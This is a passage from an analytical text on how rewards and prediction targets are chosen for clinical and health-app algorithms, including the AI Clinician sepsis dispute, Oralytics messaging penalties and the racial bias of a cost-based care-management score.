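The result also depends on the reward. Suppose the designers subtract 30 points for every high dose because high doses damage the kidneys. The average return of high-dose patients falls from 80 to 50, so both policies now have an estimated value of 50. The new policy has lost its advantage even though the patients and their treatment are the same.

In the 128 hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8% without discounting. If discounting lowers the value of survival to 88 points, as it would over 14 steps, the death rate is about 2%. The actual death rate was 16.4%, so for the estimate to be right, the AI Clinician's choice of doses for two drugs would have to prevent at least half of all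 deaths.

As a second piece of evidence, the researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. But patients who respond normally are easier to treat according to any standard policy and are more likely to live. In a later reply to critics, they added that the comparison used average doses. A patient who received a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little therefore counted as a perfect match.

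### The dispute of 2019

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained their own version of such a system on 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, to examine what it would recommend for individual patients. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, summarize Jeter and colleagues' explanation for dangerous recommendations: among severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low returns, so a rare treatment with a high but noisy value can look better.

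Jeter and colleagues also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They questioned giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure and argued for rewards based on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure.

The system's designers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the critics had tested a different model on a small part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little. They described their system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for clinical use.

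Their defence of the reward is the strongest part of the reply. They cite randomized trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival. A reward for normal blood pressure could therefore teach a system to harm patients.

The designers' reply about the no-drug policy is less convincing. They explained that importance weighting discards every patient who received a drug, so it evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system often recommends vasopressors. Those recommendations show that the system didn't simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients who count most in its own estimate may still have been atypical. The designers had also used importance weighting to choose among their 500 models.

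They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had seldom given it. They also simulated 2.5 million patients. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and stays averaged 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. Ji and colleagues later showed that the simulations produced far too many very short stays, which the matching averages had hidden.

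### A 30-point penalty for hazardous doses

Some of the original designers then tested the system for four hazards, which they defined with help from expert clinicians (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). They also counted how often doctors' recorded decisions met each definition.

| Hazard | Times a patient was at risk | Times doctors did it |
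|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 |
| The highest fluid dose, despite adequate blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 |

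Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. (The table's rows add up to slightly more, possibly because some choices count under two hazards.) The original AI Clinician made 20,079 such choices. It made fewer than doctors did for three of the hazards, and the difference for the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice to the reward and retrained the system. They set the penalty by trial and error, stopping at one large enough to change the policy. The retrained system made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than doctors and 6% fewer than the original.

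A penalty chosen this way still implies a trade-off. If survival and death remain 200 points apart, each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in survival. The system will still choose a hazardous dose if it estimates a larger gain than that, and the estimate can easily be off by 15 percentage points when the dose appears in only a few records.

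Festor and colleagues estimated values of 0 for the doctors' policy, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained one. They concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. However, as they acknowledge, they calculated the two AI scores with different rewards. A policy that made one hazardous choice in every three stays would lose 10 points to penalties even if every patient's outcome stayed the same, so the fall from 99.5 to 90 doesn't establish whether survival changed. To find out, the researchers could score both policies with the original reward and report hazardous choices separately.

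A value of 99.5 is not believable as a forecast of survival. On the original ±100 scale without discounting, a value V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200. A value of 99.5 would mean one death in 400 patients, and the doctors' value of 0 would mean half their patients died. The published 90-day death rates for the Boston patients are 18.9% in the 2018 paper and 22.5% in the 2019 reply, which would give the doctors a value of 62 or 55.

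Discounting makes 99.5 harder to explain, since even certain survival after an average stay would be worth only 88 points. Perhaps the 2022 evaluation used another scale, in which case the numbers can't be read as survival rates. Or perhaps a few short stays by survivors received most of the weight in the estimate. The second explanation fits the spread of the estimates when the researchers recalculated the value on 2,000 resamples of the data, since the middle half of the results all rounded to 99.5.

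### Penalties and prohibitions

Zhao argues that designers should enforce absolute clinical prohibitions as constraints, and not only as large negative rewards. The 18,929 hazardous choices that remained offer a test of this argument. If a system must never recommend any of the four hazards, the penalty failed, because 94% of the original system's hazardous choices remained. A constraint would remove them all. Before showing a recommendation, the software would check the proposed dose against the patient's blood pressure and other readings. If the combination met one of the hazard definitions, the software would offer the best remaining dose instead.

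Raising the penalty might not work as well as checking each patient's own readings, because the original system gives the same recommendation to every patient in a state. Suppose that one patient in ten in a state has dangerously low blood pressure and the policy recommends no treatment. A 30-point penalty would average only 3 points per patient. A 1,000-point penalty would average 100, and the policy would probably switch to treating all ten, including the nine who don't need it. A check on each patient's readings would change the recommendation only for the one at risk.

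But the definitions of the four hazards do not fit every patient. Festor and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, and that some patients with brain injuries or bleeding around the brain need unusually high pressure. Some of the untreated patients were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors may have made many of the 21,489 choices knowingly, for good reasons that the database does not contain. A strict constraint would block the right treatment for these patients, and the penalty also trained the system to avoid it.

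Zhao's advice therefore fits rules that have no exceptions and that software can check at the bedside, such as a ban on giving patients a drug when their records list an allergy to it. For presumptions like these four, an adviser could withhold the dose and ask the doctor whether an exception applies.

### Organ-failure scores as earlier rewards

Many later systems add rewards during the stay to ease the credit problem. These rewards are usually based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common reward of this type. It penalizes organ failure, rises in SOFA and rises in lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), and adds a final reward for survival.

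SOFA is an awkward reward for a system that recommends vasopressors, because its score for circulation depends on the vasopressor dose. In the standard version, low blood pressure without drugs scores 1 point, and a small dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, scores 3. Suppose a system loses 1 point for each point SOFA rises and gains 1 for each point it falls. It would lose 2 points for starting norepinephrine, even if the patient's blood pressure recovered, and regain them for stopping the drug too early, even if the pressure dropped again.

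Ignoring discounting, these gains and losses add up over a whole stay to the first SOFA score minus the last. The system can therefore increase its total reward by stopping a drug just before the data end. Potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end of the stay, would remove this incentive.

The lactate term has a different flaw, because it passes each change through a function called tanh, which shrinks large changes more than small ones. If lactate falls by 1 unit twice, the system gains 0.76 points each time. If it then rises by 2 units at once, the system loses 0.96 points, leaving a net gain of 0.56 even though lactate is back where it began. No one could control a patient's lactate so precisely, but the term still favours slow improvements and sudden relapses over a steady level.

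Another reward that Tan and colleagues describe subtracts an early-warning score, based on vital signs, at every step. The system loses 9 points for a patient who recovers over 18 steps with an average score of 0.5, but only 3.6 for one who dies after four steps with an average of 0.9. The reward for survival has to outweigh this difference, or training will favor the early death over the recovery.

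Earlier rewards may also contain less information about treatment than designers hope. Park and colleagues trained 81 models on records of 33,779 patients to predict how three measures of severity, including SOFA, would change over 6 to 18 hours. Models that received the doses predicted hardly better than models that did not. Doctors' doses varied, but perhaps too little to produce measurable differences. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have failed to use the dose information well. If the doses varied too little, a better reward can't supply the missing evidence about which doses help.

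### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues looked for a broader measure of success than survival in the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read the notes and gave each stay a score from 1 to 5:

- 1 for a sudden death
- 2 for death after a long decline
- 3 for survival with severe lasting harm
- 4 for a partial recovery
- 5 for a good recovery

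On 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

The researchers then trained a second model to assign a reward to each state and dose, so that better stays would have higher totals. If two stays have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model gives the first stay this probability of being the better one:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Reward totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that the first ranks higher. Training adjusts the rewards to match the order of the scores. It gives more weight to pairs with a large gap between scores and to notes that say more about sepsis treatment. The finished reward uses only the patient's data and doses, so it can score each four-hour block without notes.

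Across 25,370 stays, the correlation with days alive without organ support in the first week was 0.48 for the total reward, 0.38 for a survival-only reward, and 0.30 for the SOFA and lactate reward. When doctors' doses were closer to those of a policy trained on the new reward, patients tended to recover from shock sooner. The link between closer doses and mortality was about as strong as for policies trained on the older rewards. A study of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam found the same pattern, with weaker effects.

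These are associations, and the reward may reflect a familiar bias. Very sick patients receive more drugs and have worse outcomes, so a model that learns from stays with good and bad outcomes can come to penalize the drugs. The learned reward consistently penalizes higher doses for less severely ill patients. Tan and colleagues call this clinically plausible, and it may be, but hidden differences between patients could produce the same pattern.

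The comparisons adjust for age, initial severity and several other factors, but some of these differences may remain. The finding that departures from the policy are associated with heavier treatment is weaker still, because if a policy recommends low doses, doctors who depart from it will mostly be giving more.

Tan and colleagues compared the rewards by evaluating every policy on the same clinical outcomes, a kind of check that the values of 99.5 and 90 lacked. They did not use off-policy evaluation because each policy was trained on a different reward, so the estimated values would have no common scale.

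The five-point scale also includes judgments a hospital might dispute. It ranks a sudden death below a slow one and gives a 3 to a patient discharged to hospice. The patient with lung cancer would receive a low score whether or not his care followed his wishes.

### How doctors use the advice

All of these estimates assume that doctors follow the recommendations. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians responded to advice based on the AI Clinician. A larger experiment in late 2025 tested whether AI advice improved clinicians' decisions (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). In it, 228 American critical-care physicians each chose treatments for up to six complex patients described in writing. Five sepsis experts had already rated every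 treatment option.

The advice came from a different system, which found 100 similar patients in the records and recommended whichever of 12 treatments had the lowest death rate among them. Each treatment had about eight of these patients on average, so the system could also have favored a rare treatment because the few patients who received it happened to survive. Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients had given its recommendations a higher value overall than the original doctors' decisions. But its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely.

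Without advice, the physicians chose one of the experts' top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation.

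The simple model of adherence, in which a doctor either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, can't explain the 56.3%. Physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time. If they had decided the other cases as they did without advice, they would have made the best choice about 43% of the time. Many instead picked a treatment next to the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these adjusted treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further from the recommendation. Several physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them reconsider the case.

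Physicians moved towards the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The experiment used expert ratings instead of survival, and the physicians were mostly academics who had volunteered for a study of AI. It still shows a problem with training or judging such a system by how often doctors accept its recommendations. In a log of acceptances, a treatment adjusted towards the recommendation would count as a rejection, even when the recommendation had led the doctor to a better choice.

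## Phone messages whose benefits and costs arrive late

In the sepsis system, about 14 decisions share one reward, which comes months later. A health app that sends reminders, by contrast, can often measure the benefit of a message within hours, but the harm builds up over weeks as people tire of the messages and start to ignore them. Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, accounts for this harm by subtracting from its learning algorithm's reward when a message follows many others. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the design.

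Oralytics pairs a phone app with an electric toothbrush whose sensors record how long and how hard a person brushes. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, its algorithm decides whether to send a message, such as feedback on earlier brushing. Each person takes part for 70 days, or 140 decisions.

### Brushing quality as the target

The target for each brushing session is

Q = min(B − P, 180)

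Here, B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number spent pressing too hard. A person who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130, and a missed session scores 0. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. The cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from earning a higher reward by encouraging very long sessions, but it applies after the subtraction, so someone who brushes for 240 seconds and presses too hard for 60 of them scores the same as someone who brushes gently for 180.

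The designers considered adding a measure of how evenly people brush the four zones of the mouth. The toothbrush could record this only when it had a Bluetooth connection and the person stood near the docking station, and about 18% of pilot sessions lacked this data. The designers left the measure out, so brushing only the front teeth for two minutes can score 120. Trella and colleagues treat the total of Q over all sessions as the true objective, although it is a proxy for healthy teeth.

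### Why a simple algorithm needs a cost term

The Oralytics algorithm is a *contextual bandit*. It uses the person's current state to estimate the immediate reward from sending a message and from not sending one, then compares the two. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit problem as a single-step decision process in which the action does not affect the next state. A full sequential model would also learn how each message changes the person's later responses. Trella and colleagues chose a bandit because they expected the data to be too sparse and noisy to estimate a full model. The algorithm also had to run reliably throughout a clinical trial, when the team could not easily change it.

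A bandit trained on Q alone would send too many messages. The designers assumed that a message can only improve the next session or leave it unchanged. Under that assumption, an algorithm that ignores later effects gains nothing by withholding a message.

Suppose a message usually adds 10 seconds of brushing, and a user will receive 11 messages over the next week. If one more message now would halve the effect of all 11, it gains 10 seconds today and loses 55 later. A full model sends the message only if

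E[Q | send] − E[Q | don't send] > E[V(s′) | don't send] − E[V(s′) | send]

where V(s′) is the best total still obtainable from the next state. The left side is 10 and the right side is 55, so the full model doesn't send. A bandit treats the right side as zero. Oralytics puts a number chosen in advance, C, in its place by training the bandit on R = Q − C. In this example, C = 55 would lead the bandit to the full model's decision.

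Trella and colleagues call C a "crude proxy" for the delayed effect. Unlike potential-based shaping, C is meant to change which action the algorithm ranks highest. Giving the same reward to a full sequential model would be a mistake, because the burden would be counted twice, once in V and once in C.

### The penalty for two users

When the algorithm sends no message, C is zero. When it sends one,

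C = ξ₁ × [past quality > 111 and message rate > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [message rate > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Past quality and message rate are weighted averages over the last 14 decisions, with a weight of 11% on the latest and 4% on the oldest. The first term charges for bothering people who already brush well, and the second applies to everyone. With both penalties, ξ₁ and ξ₂, set at 100 for illustration, two users might look like this:

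| User | Past quality | Message rate | First term | Second term | C for another message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes well, many messages | 130 | 0.85 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Brushes poorly, few messages | 60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a message adds 10 seconds of brushing, sending it changes the reward by 10 − 200 = −190 for the first user and by +10 for the second. At a message rate of 0.6, the penalty would be 100 for the good brusher and zero for the poor one.

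The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier pilot, with times over 120 seconds counted as 120. It is demanding for a weekly average, because a person who brushes gently for 120 seconds but misses one session in ten averages 108 and doesn't count as brushing well.

The algorithm also can't reproduce these sharp thresholds, because it estimates a message's benefit with a linear formula that has one coefficient for past quality and one for message rate. The penalties therefore lower the estimated benefit gradually as the message rate rises, even at some rates where C is zero.

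### Tuning the penalties in simulation

Trella and colleagues chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulating the trial using records from 13 people who had used the toothbrush without receiving messages. They fitted a model of how likely each person was to brush and how well they brushed. They had to invent the effects of messages, so they drew them at random from distributions based on the fitted models.

The simulated users became less responsive whenever they crossed one of the thresholds in C. Depending on the version of the simulation, a message then kept 80%, 50% or none of its effect. After a week, users recovered if they were back below the thresholds, and otherwise their responsiveness fell again. For each pair of penalties, the researchers ran 100 simulated trials with 72 users. They compared the pairs by the total Q of the average user and of the user at the 25th percentile, using Q rather than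 Q − C so the results had a common scale.

Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result in every comparison, and the best penalties were larger when the loss of responsiveness was more severe. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best ξ₁ was zero, because people who brush poorly seldom trigger the first term. As a compromise, the researchers planned to set both penalties at 100 and to reconsider after collecting more data. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) also lists 100 for both penalties in its description of the Oralytics algorithm, which suggests, but does not prove, that the trial used these values.

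The simulation is weak evidence for the thresholds, because the simulated users tired of messages at exactly the points where C begins to penalize them. Real users might tire at a message rate of 0.3, or tire of the wording rather than the number of messages. The size of the penalty also depends on a guess about how much one message weakens later ones. In the earlier example, a penalty of 100 is about right if one more message eliminates the effect of the next 11, a loss of 110 seconds. If the message only halves their effect, the penalty is nearly twice as large as it should be.

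### What the trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the registered trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, and a fault in saving the data left 72 for analysis. The algorithm chose messages at random, with a higher probability when the estimated benefit was higher. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using pooled data from all participants.

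Participants scored zero in 47.7% of sessions and averaged about 131 seconds in the rest. Even a message that guaranteed a typical nonzero session would therefore add only about 63 seconds on average, so a penalty of 100 nearly bans messages above the thresholds. But the penalty seldom applied. In three-quarters of the data, the recent message rate was about 45% or lower, below both rate thresholds. The message rates alone can't show whether the penalty kept the rate down or the algorithm estimated that few messages were worth sending.

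The researchers then checked whether the algorithm had learned when messages help or had only seemed to. They built a simulator from the 72 participants' data and examined 16 states. For each state, they reran the trial 500 times with the effect of a message in that state removed. If the estimates from the real trial resembled those from the reruns, the apparent learning could easily be chance. They highlight three states:

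| Time of day | Recent quality | Recent message rate | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A message helps | Real learning |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A message does not help | Real learning |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A message helps | Probably chance |

These estimates concern the training reward, so they don't show how much the messages increased brushing. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main health analysis to later work. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that this analysis uses brushing quality instead of the reward. The team therefore saved the raw sensor data, which also lets researchers recalculate the reward with different penalties.

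The same paper describes a fault that sent some participants' phones a blank schedule of messages. If the missing messages had been recorded as sent, the algorithm would have credited those messages with any brushing that followed. Clinical staff noticed that few participants had messages scheduled, and the engineers recorded which people and decisions the fault had affected.

### Opening an app in place of eating less salt

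Unlike Oralytics, LowSalt4Life 2 (LS4L2), a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure, could not measure the behaviour it was meant to change. When a participant arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant, the phone detects the location and may send a notification encouraging them to choose food with less salt. The trial mainly tests whether timely notifications reduce sodium intake more than the app alone. In one group, a bandit algorithm learns when to send them, with updates two and four months after a participant joins.

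Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, explain why the algorithm could not learn from diet directly. Asking people what they had just eaten would burden them, many would not answer, and the answers might be wrong. Participants could not take a laboratory sodium test after every restaurant visit, and no sensor detects a low-salt choice. The researchers instead gave the algorithm a reward of 1 if the participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 otherwise. A person who opens the app may be looking up low-salt dishes. A longer window would catch more of these searches, but also more openings unrelated to the meal.

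Gonzalez and colleagues expected this proxy to work in the first months, before participants had made low-salt choices a habit, and to fail near the end if the app succeeded. By then, a participant might choose well without opening the app. A notification could still be a useful reminder, but it would earn no reward, and the algorithm would send fewer. Hypothetical figures show how this could happen:

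| | Opens the app with a notification | Opens it without one | Chooses low-salt food with a notification | Chooses it without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Last month | 15% | 10% | 80% | 60% |

The effect of a notification on app opening falls from 40 percentage points to 5, while its effect on food falls only from 30 to 20. The algorithm compares sending with not sending, so the proxy has to track the difference a notification makes, even if people who open the app also tend to eat less salt. The proxy can also overstate that difference, since a participant who taps the notification, closes the app and orders the usual meal still produces the full reward.

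The researchers accepted the risk of sending too few messages late in the trial because participants might be tired of them by then. They plan to examine after the trial whether the proxy was suitable. A statistical comparison with measured sodium intake could help settle this. The algorithm ran in a trial with real participants, but their 2025 paper covers its design and does not show whether it improved participants' diets.

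### Early messages and lasting habits

HeartSteps is an app that encourages physical activity, for example by suggesting a walk. Its aim is a lasting habit, but researchers commonly judge a suggestion by the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, estimated the longer-term effect using data from the HeartSteps trial, in which the app decided at random, at many moments, whether to send a suggestion. For each moment, Qian's method compares the expected outcome at the end of the study with and without a suggestion at that moment, leaving the rest of the random schedule unchanged.

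Suggestions early in the study had a stronger effect on final habits than later ones, even though their effect had more time to fade. A reward that counted only the next 30 minutes would not reflect this difference, because it would be the same for an early and a late suggestion that led to the same number of steps.

The method also captures burden. In one of Qian's mathematical examples, each message adds β to the final outcome, and each pair of consecutive messages subtracts α. If the app sends every other message with probability p, one more message in the middle of the study changes the outcome by

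β − 2αp

With β = 5 and α = 4, the change is +1 when p is 0.5 and −1 when p is 0.75, so the same message helps on a light schedule but harms on a heavy one. Designers could therefore base a cost term such as C on estimates from randomised messages. The Oralytics designers had no such estimates because nobody in their pilots had received messages. The estimates would apply only to schedules similar to the one in the trial.

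### Dividing a weekly score among twelve decisions

The ADAPT trial, scheduled to start in autumn 2026, will use the HeartSteps app with people in cardiac rehabilitation. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm that will choose activity suggestions for about 75 of the 150 participants over 36 weeks. The algorithm aims to improve how people feel about being active, because people with more positive feelings about activity tend to do more of it later. A 12-question survey will measure these feelings once a week, but some participants will skip it or receive a version with only three questions. The algorithm will make 12 decisions each week, two a day from Monday to Saturday.

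The reward is therefore an estimate of the weekly score. The algorithm predicts the score from the previous week's data. It then corrects the prediction with whatever measurements arrive, such as the short survey, step counts and daily reports of how participants expect activity to feel. If a participant completes the full survey, the actual score replaces the estimate.

The algorithm tracks how useful each participant finds the app, instead of applying a fixed penalty for frequent messages. It estimates this from survey answers, page views and how often the person wears an activity tracker. A drop in perceived usefulness one week can lower the activity score the next. The algorithm adds changes in the estimate to the reward as potential-based shaping.

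The weekly score still doesn't show which suggestions earned it. Suppose the score is 60 for a week with 12 decisions. Dividing it equally gives each decision 5 points, whether or not the suggestion had any effect. *Reward redistribution* uses what happened after each decision to divide the score unequally. It might give 8 points to a suggestion that preceded a long walk, 2 to one that preceded an afternoon on the sofa, and 5 to each of the other ten decisions. The algorithm then learns from these 12 rewards.

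But the division can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. For example, if people walk more on days when they already feel good, redistribution could credit a suggestion for a walk the person would have taken anyway.

Liu and colleagues have compared these methods only in simulation. They built the simulator from the records of 28 people in an earlier trial and ran 200 simulated trials with 75 participants each. The standard algorithm and the version with shaping alone did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only the combination of shaping and redistribution did better. Its advantage was small in two of the three simulated settings and clear only where suggestions had the strongest effects.

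A weekly discount factor of 0.9 also gave better results over 36 weeks than a factor of 0.5, which gives little weight to scores more than two weeks ahead.

Both the algorithm and the simulator follow a diagram of causes and effects drawn up with expert knowledge. As with the Oralytics simulation, the algorithm could do well in the simulator even if their shared assumptions were wrong. Liu and colleagues plan to use shaping and redistribution in the trial, and call for checks on the diagram after deployment.

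### When to ask the user

An app can also reduce its uncertainty by asking people how they are doing, but surveys are a burden too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that decides each day whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active and whether to send a walking suggestion. Too many surveys or suggestions reduce the user's engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective.

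They divide the value of a survey into an immediate benefit, which is never negative, and a delayed effect, which can be. Suppose a user is equally likely to feel committed or uncommitted, and a suggestion is worth +4 points if the user is committed and −2 if not. Without a survey, the app does best to send the suggestion, for an average of 1 point. With a survey, it can send the suggestion only if the user is committed, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 points. The survey is therefore worth sending if the resulting loss in later engagement is less than 1 point. If the suggestion were worth +4 to a committed user and +1 to an uncommitted one, the app would send it either way, and the survey would have no immediate benefit.

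The user's commitment is also the reward. When the app doesn't survey the user, the algorithm uses its best estimate of commitment instead. If the estimates are accurate on average, the algorithm has no incentive to skip surveys that might show low commitment, unlike the hospital system, which might stop suggesting blood tests to avoid bad results.

Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm in 42 simulated environments, each built from one HeartSteps participant's data, but not on people. When surveys did no harm, asking every day worked best. When surveys did some harm, letting the algorithm choose when to ask worked significantly better in settings where the user's commitment sufficiently affected whether a suggestion would help. In other settings with harmful surveys, never asking worked best, partly because the algorithm needed time to learn how much harm the surveys did. Never asking did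 much worse when the app's passive measurements, such as unprompted activity, carried no information about commitment.

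## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems chose patients for extra care using a score that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. They treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

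The score came from a system trained on past records to predict a number. Unlike an agent trained by reward, the system chose no actions and had no return to maximise. But its designers still had to choose which number, called the *target* or *label*, would stand for what health systems wanted. An agent rewarded for cutting costs would have the same fault, and could also earn reward by keeping sick people away from doctors.

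### How the score selected patients

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the care-management programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

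Outside researchers seldom see how commercial software works. In this case they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, and could check the same score against both the patients' later costs and their later health.

### Equal scores and unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

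The researchers then simulated a hospital with no such gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the gap, but a better score might not achieve it, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a score would have to predict.

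Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the score only against cost, its target, would have found it fair to both groups.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. A patient with four conditions that each cost $2,000 a year to treat has the same annual cost, $8,000, as a patient with five conditions that each cost $1,600. A perfect prediction of cost would give both patients the same score, so predicting cost more accurately can't fix the problem.

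Cost rises with illness because sicker people use more care, but it also depends on access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than for White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors.

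More data can even make such a score worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a condition under which this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible new one. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)

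have opposite signs on average. In other words, among people with the same existing inputs, Z rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

Suppose two patients had the same medical costs last year, but one lives far from any clinic. People who live far away tend to seek care less often, so the distant patient is probably sicker. Greater distance then predicts both lower costs next year and worse health. Adding distance to the model would make its cost predictions more accurate but lower the sicker patient's score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in simulations of crime in which police are more likely to arrest people in some neighbourhoods for the same behaviour. Designers usually have no data on the true outcome, so they often have to rely on assumptions they can't verify when deciding whether to include an input.

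### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

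| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of the targets. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

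Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen from among them.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the analysis used existing records, it shows that the new scores matched illness more evenly between the two groups, but not whether the patients they would select would become healthier.

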